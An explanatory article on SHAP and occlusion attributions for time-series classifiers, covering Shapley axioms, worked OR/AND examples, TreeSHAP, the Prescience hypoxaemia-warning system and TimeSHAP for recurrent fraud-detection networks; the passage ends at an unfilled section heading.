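# SHAP values and occlusion as explanations of time-series classifiers

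## Time-series classifiers, Shapley values and occlusion

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as the voltage between two electrodes on a patient's chest or the payments that leave a bank account. A time-series classifier is a computer model that assigns such a sequence to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "normal rhythm" or "atrial fibrillation". Engineers fit the model to examples whose class they already know. The fitted model usually has so many parameters that nobody can tell from them why it put one patient's trace in a particular class. SHAP and occlusion are two methods for explaining such a result. Both hide parts of the input, run the classifier again and record how its output changes, then give each part a score for how much it mattered. They differ in which parts they hide together, and on some very simple classifiers this difference is enough to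 produce quite different scores.

### What a classifier receives and returns

A time-series classifier takes as input a table of numbers, with a row for each channel and a column for each time point measured. A channel is one of several signals that an instrument records in parallel, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard recording of the heart's electrical activity. These tables can be large. *Interpretable Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Heart Disease Classification* (Ayano, Schwenker and colleagues, 2022) lists the main collections for training ECG classifiers. One of them, PTB-XL, has 21,837 recordings in 71 classes, each with 12 leads and 500 measurements per second on each lead. Ten seconds of such a recording contain 5,000 time points and 60,000 numbers.

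*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier as a mapping from inputs to a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per class. If the numbers always add up to 1, they are probabilities. An explanation deals with one of them at a time. The analyst picks a class, usually the one with the highest number, and its number is the score, written f(x) for an input x. Picking another class is also legitimate and gives another explanation. For example, a doctor may want to know why the model gave atrial fibrillation 30 per cent, even though it gave normal rhythm 70 per cent.

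Attributions also depend on the scale of the score being explained. For models with several classes, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines f(x) as the raw number that a network computes before converting it to a probability. Evidence can change that number considerably while barely changing a probability that is already close to 1, so two analysts who explain "the output" of the same network may be dividing up different quantities.

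A neural network can take the whole, unmodified table as input. A convolutional network, for example, slides short numerical templates, learned in training, along the signal and computes how well each one matches at each position. Further layers then turn these results into a score for each class.

Engineers usually give tree ensembles a much smaller set of summary features, such as the mean heart rate or the length of a particular wave, instead of the raw signal. A decision tree is a branching sequence of comparisons, each between one feature and one threshold, and an ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many such trees. These comparisons work badly on raw signals because heartbeats do not begin at the same time point in every recording. The voltage at time point 2,310 can be the peak of a beat in one patient and the pause between beats in another.

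Left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's conduction system, shows the difference between classifying from computed features and classifying from the raw signal. Each heartbeat on an ECG includes a sharp spike, the QRS complex, that normally lasts about 0.08 seconds. Ayano and colleagues list a QRS complex longer than 0.12 seconds as one of the signs of the block. A tree that has QRS duration among its features can check this with one comparison. A network that takes in 500 voltages per second isn't given the duration as a number, so it has to distinguish a spike 40 time points wide from one more than 60 wide using the voltages alone.

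An explanation of the tree ensemble is a short list of named quantities, perhaps with QRS duration near the top, and does not indicate which heartbeat was responsible. An explanation of the network gives a number for each stretch of signal. These numbers show where the evidence is, but the reader has to work out whether the width, height or slope of the spike affected the classification.

### Attribution maps

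An attribution map assigns a number to each part of the input. A positive number means that the part raised the classifier's score, and a negative number means that it lowered the score. The parts can be single time points, whole channels, summary features or segments. A segment is a run of consecutive time points that the analyst treats as one feature.

A feature's contribution is always relative to some reference value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a linear model, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a coefficient $\beta_i$ and adds up the results. Taking $\beta_i x_i$ as the feature's contribution implicitly compares its actual value with zero, which is not a neutral reference for a feature such as heart rate.

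An attribution map for one prediction is a local explanation. A global explanation summarises many local ones, commonly by averaging the absolute value of each feature's contribution over a dataset. This is straightforward for summary features such as QRS duration, which measures the same thing in every patient. Averaging over raw time points makes sense only after the recordings are aligned beat by beat. Averaging also hides rare cases, so a feature that decides the outcome for one patient in a hundred will be near the bottom of a global ranking.

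Both local and global attribution maps describe the classifier, not the heart. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as causal effects, which they regard as a major source of misreading in high-stakes fields. When an analyst replaces a stretch of an ECG with a flat line, only the data given to the classifier is altered. If the score falls, it depended on that stretch, but it takes cardiological evidence to establish whether the stretch is related to the disease.

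### The Shapley value

SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in his 1953 paper "A value for n-person games". Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come in. The profit is known for every possible set of employees, and the problem is to decide how much of the total each employee should get.

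Call the set of all players N, and their number n. A coalition S is any subset of them, and v(S) is what that coalition earns on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of player i to the coalition S, which is what S earns with i minus what it earns without i. The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i, including the empty one. The fraction weights each contribution by the probability that, if all n players enter a room one at a time in random order, i finds exactly the members of S already there. There are n! possible orders. In |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S enter before i and the remaining players enter after. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average marginal contribution over all orders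 of arrival. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the coalition of both other players.

Four axioms single out this rule. No other way of dividing the proceeds satisfies all of them.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between what everyone earns together and what the empty coalition earns.
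- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition receive the same value.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in the two.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Shapley needed only three axioms. According to Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom already contained the clause about null players, which later writers made a separate axiom.

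Efficiency is the property people mostly want in an explanation, because it means the values in the map fully account for one number. Additivity is useful in practice with tree ensembles. When the score is the sum of many trees' outputs, an analyst can compute the Shapley values for each tree separately and add them up.

### From players to features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied Shapley values to classifiers in 2010, treating the features of one input as the players and the change in the score as the proceeds. Lundberg and Lee introduced the name SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a constant plus one number per feature, and proved that only Shapley values combine that form with three properties they considered desirable. The numbers must add up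 to the score, and a feature absent from the input must get zero. The third property, consistency, is that if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all grow or stay the same, that feature's number must not fall.

Shapley values are defined for a game that has a value for every coalition, but a classifier scores only complete inputs. A network built for 5,000 time points on 12 leads cannot run on 3,000 of them, and most other models cannot handle missing inputs either. One solution is to train a separate model for every subset of the features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done in earlier work. With n features, this requires 2ⁿ models, and the explanation would then describe the retrained models as well as the one in use.

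SHAP fills the holes instead. The features in the coalition keep their actual values, and every hidden feature takes its value from a background, which may be a single series or a set of example series. With a set, the analyst averages the scores:

$$v(S)=\text{average over background series } b \text{ of } f(x_S,\,b_{\text{rest}}).$$

Here $x_S$ is the visible part of the input and $b_{\text{rest}}$ is the background values everywhere else. For time series, the players are often larger than single time points. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), for example, uses blocks of several channels over a stretch of time as players and replaces each value in a hidden block with the mean of its channel.

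When every feature is visible, v(N) is the score f(x), and when every feature is hidden, v(∅) is the average score on the background. By efficiency, the SHAP values sum to the difference between these two scores. For a patient who scores 0.9, they sum to 0.2 against a background of patients who average 0.7, and to 0.8 against healthy controls who average 0.1.

The uniqueness proof is also limited because the axioms determine how to divide a game's payout but not how to define the game. Each choice of background defines a different game with its own unique Shapley values, and many of the problems with SHAP on time series begin with the choice of replacement values. Sarpong and Commey say that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that an attribution map is meaningful only together with the assumptions behind it.

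### Occlusion

Occlusion comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square over the photograph, covering one part at a time, and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but left a ball visible, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

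In another of their photographs, of a car, the internal feature detector with the strongest response reacted to the lettering, but the score depended most on the wheel. Other ways of looking into a network can therefore mislead, because what a part of the network responds to can differ from what the final score depends on. Occlusion measures the score's dependence directly.

On a time series the square becomes a window. Let w be the length of the window and s the stride, the number of time points by which it moves at each step. For position k, make a copy $x^{(k)}$ of the series in which replacement values stand in for time points (k − 1)s + 1 to (k − 1)s + w. The occlusion value at that position is

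$$a_k=f(x)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr).$$

A positive value means the score fell when the window was hidden. The analyst must choose the window length, the stride and the replacement value, which may be zero, a mean, noise, or values from other recordings. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a fixed step width for images and a variant that covers the image with random pixels instead of the grey that Zeiler and Fergus used. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes a version for time series that replaces the hidden values with the corresponding values from a set of background samples.

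For a ten-second ECG at 500 measurements per second, a window of 40 time points is just long enough to hide one normal QRS complex. With a stride of 20, the window has 249 positions, so the occlusion map takes 250 runs of the classifier, including one on the intact recording. If the window covers all 12 leads at once, the map shows when the evidence occurs but not on which lead. Hiding one lead at a time takes about twelve times as many runs. Because the stride is shorter than the window, most time points fall into two windows, and their two values are usually averaged.

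Window length affects whether occlusion detects an important region, as well as the resolution of the explanation. Neighbouring measurements in a physical signal tend to be similar, so a network's output may barely change when occlusion removes five time points from the middle of a spike. A very long window will produce a drop in the output somewhere, but does not show which of the many features inside it mattered.

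Occlusion computes one of the terms that the Shapley value averages. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which puts 26 explanation methods into one framework, defines a feature's occlusion value as the score with all features minus the score with all features but that one. This is the marginal contribution of the player who arrives last in a game. The Shapley value gives this term a weight of 1/n and averages it with the player's contributions to all smaller coalitions. Covert and colleagues point out that occlusion still satisfies symmetry, additivity and the null-player axiom. It does not satisfy efficiency, so occlusion values need not sum to the difference between the score with all features and the score with none. Occlusion is attractive because it requires less computation. It takes one run of the classifier for each separate segment, whereas the exact Shapley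 formula requires a value for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

### One series under two rules

Considering each feature only as the last to arrive can miss its influence, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed with a thought experiment. The result of "1 OR 1" is 1. If the first value is masked, the result of "something OR 1" is still 1, so the first value appears irrelevant. By the same reasoning the second value appears irrelevant too, and the result seems to depend on neither.

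The same thing can happen with a time series. Take a series with three segments, A, B and C, where A and B each contain a spike and C doesn't. The background series has no spikes. An OR classifier returns 0.9 if A or B contains a spike, and 0.1 otherwise. An AND classifier returns 0.9 only if both A and B contain a spike, and 0.1 otherwise. Both classifiers give this series 0.9. The scores for all eight coalitions are as follows.

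| Visible segments | Score under OR | Score under AND |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, C | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Occlusion uses only the last four rows. Under the OR rule, hiding A leaves B and C, with a score of 0.9, so A gets 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B also gets 0, because hiding it leaves the spike in A. C gets 0 because it contains no spike. The map is blank, although the spikes are the only reason for the high score. Under the AND rule, hiding A lowers the score to 0.1, so A gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. B also gets 0.8, and C again gets 0. These values add up to 1.6, twice the 0.8 by which the score exceeds the background.

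For the Shapley value of A, take the four coalitions without A and their weights. Under the OR rule, A adds 0.8 to the empty coalition (weight 1/3), nothing to B (1/6), 0.8 to C (1/6) and nothing to B and C together (1/3):

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.8)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac13(0)=0.4.$$

Under the AND rule, A adds nothing until B is visible:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac16(0)+\tfrac13(0.8)=0.4.$$

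B gets the same as A by symmetry, and C gets 0 as a null player.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, OR rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, AND rule | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Shapley, OR rule | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shapley, AND rule | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The two Shapley rows agree because A arrives before B in three of the six orders and after B in the other three. The whole 0.8 goes to whichever of A and B arrives earlier under OR, and to whichever arrives later under AND, so each averages 0.4 in both cases. The same values follow from the axioms alone, since C is a null player, A and B are interchangeable, and the total must be 0.8.

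Occlusion misses redundant evidence, which the classifier could do without because the same evidence is available elsewhere in the series. Shapley values do find it, but they do not distinguish an OR classifier, which needs either spike, from an AND classifier, which needs both. If an electrode slips and the spike in A disappears, the OR classifier gives the same diagnosis and the AND classifier gives a different one, but a doctor could not tell from a map of 0.4, 0.4, 0 which to expect.

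Redundancy of this kind is common in real signals. A resting heart beats about ten times in ten seconds, and a QRS complex that is too wide in one beat will often be too wide in the next, so hiding one beat still leaves nine others. Many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest response within a stretch of the signal. A detector whose maximum is taken over the whole recording comes close to an OR rule, since one good match anywhere is enough. A longer occlusion window helps when the duplicates are side by side. Under the OR rule, for example, hiding A and B together lowers the score by 0.8. A longer window helps little when the duplicates recur every second, because a window that covers them all covers the entire recording.

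Lundberg and Lee tested a similar pair of cases on people. In one, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. In the other, three men gave 5, 4 and 0 correct answers on a quiz and together earned 5 dollars, an amount set by the best result among them. The researchers asked 30 participants to divide the credit in the sickness case and 52 in the quiz case, and the answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the two rival methods in the study. For the patient with both symptoms, the Shapley formula gives each symptom 1 point. Occlusion would give each −3, because removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. For the quiz, the Shapley formula gives the men 3, 2 and 0 dollars, and occlusion gives them 1, 0 and 0.

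The result is good evidence that Shapley values match people's sense of fair credit, but much weaker evidence that they convey what a model does. A reader who learns only that fever and cough each contributed 1 point could not tell that fever alone scores 5.

The missing information is in the interaction between the features. In the OR case, each spike alone is worth 0.8 and the pair is also worth 0.8, which is 0.8 less than the sum of their separate effects. In the AND case, each spike alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 0.8, which is 0.8 more than the sum. The Shapley value splits the interaction evenly between the spikes and adds it to their separate effects, so each spike gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 under OR and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 under AND. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduces SHAP interaction values, which form a matrix with each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the interactions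 off it. For the series above, the diagonal entries for A and B would be 0.8 under OR and 0 under AND. The matrix has n² entries for n features, which makes it hard to draw over a heart trace.

Comparing the sums of the Shapley and occlusion maps is a check that takes less computation. In the example, the occlusion values add up to 0 under OR and 1.6 under AND, while the Shapley values add up to 0.8. An occlusion sum far below the Shapley total suggests redundant evidence, and one far above it suggests evidence that works only in combination. This is a rough guide at best, because a real classifier can contain both patterns, and their effects may cancel out in the sum.

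### Estimating Shapley values

Three segments form eight coalitions, few enough to list by hand, but twenty segments form more than a million. Treating every time point as a player is infeasible without grouping or approximation. Four methods of computing or estimating Shapley values recur in work on time series.

Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP runs the classifier on randomly selected coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the scores. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's Shapley value sampling reveals the features one at a time in random orders and averages the change in score from each feature across those orders. TreeSHAP uses the branching structure of decision trees to compute the values for a tree ensemble without going through every coalition. DeepSHAP works backwards through a neural network, assigning contributions layer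 by layer. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) describes it as averaging the results over a number of background examples.

KernelSHAP and sampling need only the classifier's scores, so they work on any model, including some widely used time-series classifiers, such as MultiRocket, that don't provide gradients. But both rely on random draws, so two runs on the same heartbeat can give somewhat different maps. More draws bring the estimates closer to the true Shapley values, but they don't fix the confusion of OR with AND, because it is also present in the exact values.

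TreeSHAP and DeepSHAP are much faster, but TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models and DeepSHAP only on neural networks. DeepSHAP also uses linear approximations for the non-linear parts of the network in its backward pass, so its results can differ from the network's Shapley values even with a very large background set.

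## SHAP on boosted trees: warnings of low blood oxygen in surgery

During an operation, a sensor clipped to the patient's finger estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's oxygen-carrying capacity in use. This measurement reveals hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, only once it has begun. Researchers at the University of Washington built a system called Prescience to warn of hypoxaemia a few minutes ahead and to list the reasons for each warning. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues first described it in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017). A journal version followed in 2018, and Lundberg's doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine* (2019), includes it with further results. The developers provided explanations in response to anaesthetists who, according to a University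 of Washington news release, told them they were not satisfied with just a prediction and wanted to know why.

The data came from 53,126 operations at two hospitals, whose record system stored readings from the patient monitor and the ventilator every minute, along with drug doses, diagnoses and notes. Lundberg and colleagues counted an oxygen saturation of 92 per cent or less as hypoxaemia. At each minute, the model estimates the probability that hypoxaemia will occur within the next five minutes, which leaves the anaesthetist some time to act. Before the operation starts, a second model estimates the risk of hypoxaemia at any point during it.

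### From monitor signals to a risk score

A tree ensemble needs the same list of features at every minute, but the record keeps growing and some readings arrive irregularly. Prescience therefore summarises each monitor signal with moving averages that give older readings less weight. A reading that is $a$ minutes old gets the weight $2^{-a/h}$, where $h$ is the half-life in minutes. Lundberg and colleagues used half-lives of six seconds, one minute and five minutes, and added a measure of variability with a half-life of five minutes. When readings are a minute apart, the six-second average is practically the latest reading, because the one before it has about a thousandth of the weight. In the five-minute average, a reading from five minutes ago has half the weight of the latest. With drug doses, patient details and words from the notes, the list came to 3,905 features.

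Prescience is a gradient boosting machine. Training adds one decision tree at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier trees and adding a fraction of its output to the total. The model has 1,242 trees, each at most six comparisons deep, and was trained on about eight million minutes of surgery. The total is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which a last step converts to the probability p.

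On the full test data, Lundberg reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random minute before hypoxaemia above a random minute without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Because hypoxaemia is rare, even a good ranking produces many false alarms. A version trained on 175,000 operations could catch 44 per cent of the minutes before hypoxaemia if users accepted seven false alarms in every ten, but only 9 per cent if they accepted three.

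### The explanations on the screen

Prescience displays SHAP values as multipliers of the odds, because contributions that add on the log-odds scale multiply on the odds scale. In one example, the patient's odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times the typical odds. The display broke this down into factors of 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low tidal volume (the volume of gas in each breath), 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else.

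Prescience estimated SHAP values by sampling coalitions rather than with TreeSHAP, although its model consists of trees. The 2017 version used the coalitions with the largest Shapley weights and stopped once the estimate varied little. The background was 20 representative records in place of the whole dataset. The calculation took less than five seconds. Each player was a whole signal, so the three averages of oxygen saturation and its variability entered or left a coalition together.

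As a check, the researchers applied occlusion to summary features, replacing one signal at a time with values from other records and measuring the change in the model's output. The results agreed closely with the SHAP values for carbon dioxide in exhaled breath (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect linear relation) and somewhat less closely for the oxygen concentration in the inhaled gas (R² = 0.81). Strong redundancy or strong interactions would have made the two methods disagree, so the agreement suggests that these two signals affect the model's output fairly independently. The agreement does not rule out errors caused by the replacement values, because both methods choose those values in much the same way.

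Some of the listed reasons are not causes. In one operation, the explanation included succinylcholine, a muscle relaxant. Lundberg explains that the hospitals gave it to patients whose airways were likely to be difficult to manage, so the drug was a proxy for that danger. The training data also reflect the anaesthetists' actions. If they reliably treat patients who show a certain sign, the model can learn to associate the sign with low risk, even though those patients need the treatment.

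### The test with anaesthetists

Five practising anaesthetists looked at recorded operations on a web page and estimated how many times higher or lower than normal the risk of low blood oxygen was. They judged the risk before the operation in 198 cases and at 523 moments during operations. The researchers split the cases into two sets. Three anaesthetists had Prescience's help on the first set only, and the other two had it on the second set only, so nobody judged the same case both with and without help.

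| AUC | Before the operation | During the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthetists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthetists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The system clearly improved the anaesthetists' predictions, but the test cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the risk score, because they saw either both or neither. The score may account for all of the improvement, since the last row of the table shows that the anaesthetists would have done better by copying it than they did with the score and explanation together. Lundberg and colleagues note that when the anaesthetists moved away from the system's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The explanations evidently did not enable them to identify the cases in which the model was wrong.

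The test was also artificial in ways that affect the researchers' claims about practice. About a third of the test moments preceded hypoxaemia, far more than in a real operation, and the researchers chose drops that followed ten minutes of stable, normal saturation. They estimated that Prescience could raise the share of events that doctors anticipate from 15 to 30 per cent, or 2.4 million more events a year in the United States. They assumed the 15 per cent and extrapolated the rest from five people looking at recordings. Lundberg calls for trials during live operations.

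The researchers also asked four anaesthetists which factors mattered most, and their answers broadly matched the model's global ranking. But the anaesthetists ranked lung disease second and asthma fourth for predictions before surgery, and neither was important in Prescience's predictions. Lundberg says this is probably because the notes seldom mentioned them, and only 3 per cent mentioned asthma. A factor can therefore rank low globally because it is poorly recorded or because it is weakly linked to the outcome.

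### How TreeSHAP works

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced the TreeSHAP algorithm, which replaces sampling with an exact calculation. The algorithm runs a tree with some features hidden. When a comparison uses a visible feature, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the patient's value. When a comparison uses a hidden feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went down it. The coalition's score v(S) is the weighted average of the values at the leaves, where the branches end. Another version of TreeSHAP fills in hidden features from a background set, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions give different values when features are correlated.

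A small example tree makes two comparisons. It first checks whether the one-minute average of oxygen saturation is below 96 per cent. Of 100 training examples, 80 are at or above 96 per cent and end in a leaf with a score of 0.1. For the other 20, the tree checks whether tidal volume is below 0.4 litres. The 10 at or above 0.4 litres get a score of 0.3, and the 10 below it get 0.9. The patient's values are below both thresholds, so the tree returns 0.9. The four coalitions score as follows.

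- Neither feature visible: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.20
- Only saturation visible: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60
- Only tidal volume visible: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26
- Both visible: 0.90

If saturation enters first, it adds 0.40 and tidal volume then adds 0.30. If tidal volume enters first, it adds 0.06 and saturation then adds 0.64. The averages, 0.52 for saturation and 0.18 for tidal volume, sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.90 and 0.20. Older methods for trees gave each feature the change in the average score as the patient moved down the tree. Here they would give saturation 0.40 and tidal volume 0.30, which undervalues saturation, the feature at the top, because only one order of entry is counted.

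TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions by working through the leaves of the tree. Whether a patient reaches a leaf depends only on the features compared on the path to it, and every other feature is a null player for that leaf. Each feature $j$ on the path has two numbers. The first, $o_j$, applies when the feature is visible and is 1 if the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 if it leads away. The second, $z_j$, applies when the feature is hidden and is the share of training examples that took the branch towards the leaf. A leaf with score $\ell$ and $d$ different features on its path then adds this amount to the Shapley value of feature $i$:

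$$\ell\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\,e_k .$$

Each way of making $k$ of the other $d-1$ features visible gives a product, with a factor of $o_j$ for each visible feature and $z_j$ for each hidden one, and $e_k$ is the sum of these products. The Shapley weight depends only on how many features are visible, so the algorithm can store one total for each coalition size without listing the coalitions. The total $e_k$ is the coefficient of $y^k$ in the polynomial $\prod_{j\ne i}(z_j+o_j y)$, which the algorithm can build one factor at a time.

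*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) calls the two operations EXTEND and UNWIND. EXTEND adds a feature as the algorithm moves down the tree, and UNWIND removes one. The algorithm uses UNWIND at each leaf, to leave out the feature whose SHAP value it is computing, and wherever a path splits on the same feature twice.

In the small tree, the leaf with a score of 0.9 has o = 1 and z = 0.2 for saturation, and o = 1 and z = 0.5 for tidal volume. This leaf contributes 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) × (½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1) = 0.54 to saturation's SHAP value. The same calculation applies to the other leaves.

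| Leaf | Score | Credit to saturation | Credit to tidal volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation not low | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Saturation low, tidal volume not low | 0.3 | 0.06 | −0.09 |
| Both low | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Total | | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The totals match those from the four coalitions. Adding or removing one feature takes a number of steps proportional to the depth D, and each leaf requires up to about D such operations. With T trees of L leaves each, the running time is therefore proportional to TLD². An ensemble of Prescience's size has at most 64 leaves per tree, which makes TLD² about 2.9 million, a trivial amount of work for a computer. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces D² to D, which matters mainly for deep trees.

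### What a summary feature leaves out

Even an exact Shapley value for a summary feature does not show which moment in the trace mattered. Suppose a patient's tidal volume has long been 0.5 litres and the latest reading is 0.1. The five-minute average falls to about 0.45 litres, nearly the same as after half an hour of steady 0.45-litre breaths. An explanation that names "tidal volume, five-minute average" would be identical in the two cases, although the first patient has almost stopped breathing and the second is breathing slightly less deeply than before. The six-second average would differ between the two cases, but Prescience's display combines all the summaries of a signal into one entry.

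Prescience recovers some of the timing by explaining each minute's prediction separately and plotting the explanations side by side. In Lundberg's example, the predicted risk jumps because the contribution of tidal volume grows, and hypoxaemia follows. The plot shows when the predicted risk changed, but not how old the readings behind the change were.

SHAP also divides credit among summaries of the same signal. Suppose boosting replaces the small tree with three trees of the same shape, each with scores a third as large. One uses the six-second average of saturation, one the one-minute average and one the five-minute average. If the patient is low on all three and the training examples divide as before, the total score is still 0.9. By additivity, each average now gets 0.52/3, or about 0.17, while tidal volume keeps its 0.18 and moves to the top of the list. A reader would conclude that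 breathing was the main concern, although the three saturation averages together contribute almost three times as much.

Chance can determine which summary a tree uses, because near-copies offer almost equally good comparisons and each Prescience tree was fitted to a random half of the training data. In their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) write that SHAP may divide credit arbitrarily between similar measurements, such as systolic and mean arterial blood pressure.

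Treating the whole signal as one player, as Prescience did, solves the ranking problem. Adding up the separate values afterwards works in the example above but not always. Suppose the score rises only if the one-minute average of saturation, its five-minute average and tidal volume are all low, and none of them is low in the background. Each feature gets a third of the rise, so the oxygen signal's two features add up to two thirds, whereas the signal would get half as a single player alongside tidal volume.

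### Newer models and the missing trial

*Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses much finer data, with six signals recorded every two seconds from 800 children at one South Korean hospital and 134 at another. Its models use one minute of readings to predict whether saturation will drop below 95 per cent in the next minute. Boosted trees can use these raw readings because every window ends at the moment of prediction, so the thirtieth reading is always the latest.

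The boosted trees were the best of four models at the first hospital, with an AUC of 0.86, and the worst at the second, with 0.79. An explanation of the boosted trees at the first hospital would therefore have described a model whose accuracy did not carry over to the second. The AUC of a transformer, a type of neural network, rose from 0.79 at the first hospital to 0.85 at the second. False alarms remained a problem for all four models.

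Baek and colleagues report SHAP values by signal, which rank oxygen saturation, inhaled oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide above the ventilator measurements. This ranking does not show which seconds mattered, so they tested timing separately by giving the boosted trees ten seconds of readings instead of sixty. The AUC fell only from 0.855 to 0.836, and they conclude that the model relies mainly on absolute values just before the event and hardly on trends. That is difficult to reconcile with their preprocessing, which rescales each signal within each one-minute window to run from 0 to 1. A fall from 99 to 97 per cent and a fall from 97 to 95 then become the same input. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, also dropped by about a fifth, from 0.182 to 0.144, so the earlier readings contributed something.

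SHAP values are easy to misread because their sign does not show whether the measurement was high or low. Most SHAP values for the ventilator measurements were negative, and the researchers mistakenly take this to mean that higher measurements may worsen the outcome.

Wang and colleagues find that SHAP has become the dominant explanation method in anaesthesia research, but that no prospective trial has compared a model with explanations against the same model without them. The question left open by the Prescience test therefore remains unanswered. They add that even if blood pressure before anaesthesia is the strongest predictor of low blood pressure afterwards, raising it beforehand would not necessarily prevent the drop.

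A warning can be useful without an explanation. Wang and colleagues cite randomised trials in which a commercial device, the Hypotension Prediction Index, reduced the time patients spent with low blood pressure, although its algorithm is secret. To find out what explanations add, they propose randomised trials with three groups: standard care, predictions alone, and predictions with explanations. The trials would measure outcomes such as the incidence of low blood pressure and length of hospital stay, and whether anaesthetists change the drug dose.

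## SHAP on a recurrent network: bank account takeover

Prescience's designers chose half-lives to set how fast old readings fade, whereas a recurrent neural network learns this from its training data. The network processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. An event can therefore change the score long after it happened, through the hidden state alone. In 2020 João Bento and colleagues at Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, introduced TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for such networks. They tried it on a network trained on a real bank's data to detect account takeover.

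In an account takeover, a criminal gains control of a customer's account and moves the money out. The evidence is usually spread over several events. Many customers make large transfers or register new phones, but a new phone followed within minutes by a login and a large transfer is suspicious. The network processes a customer's history of such events, each described by the same set of features, and returns a fraud score. The events are irregularly spaced in time, so a "time point" here means an event's position in the list.

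### What the hidden state carries

A common type of recurrent network, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), updates each number in its hidden state by the rule

$$h_t=z_t\,h_{t-1}+(1-z_t)\,\tilde h_t .$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the old value, $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate value that the network computes from the new event and the old state, and $z_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1. If the gate stays at 0.9, 12 per cent of an old value remains after 20 events and about 0.5 per cent after 50. If it stays at 0.999, 95 per cent remains after 50. The network recomputes the gate at every event, so it can drop routine logins quickly and keep a trace of one unusual event for a long time.

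This causes trouble for an analyst who applies ordinary SHAP to the features of the latest event and leaves the hidden state as it is. The latest event then gets all the credit, because only its features are players. *GroupSegment-SHAP* repeats a warning from earlier work that, for this kind of model, off-the-shelf explainers can give past events too little credit and the current input too much. TimeSHAP makes the past events players as well. When it hides an event, it reruns the network, which changes every later hidden state. The change in the score therefore includes the event's delayed effects, and the analyst doesn't have to interpret the hidden state.

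### KernelSHAP as a regression

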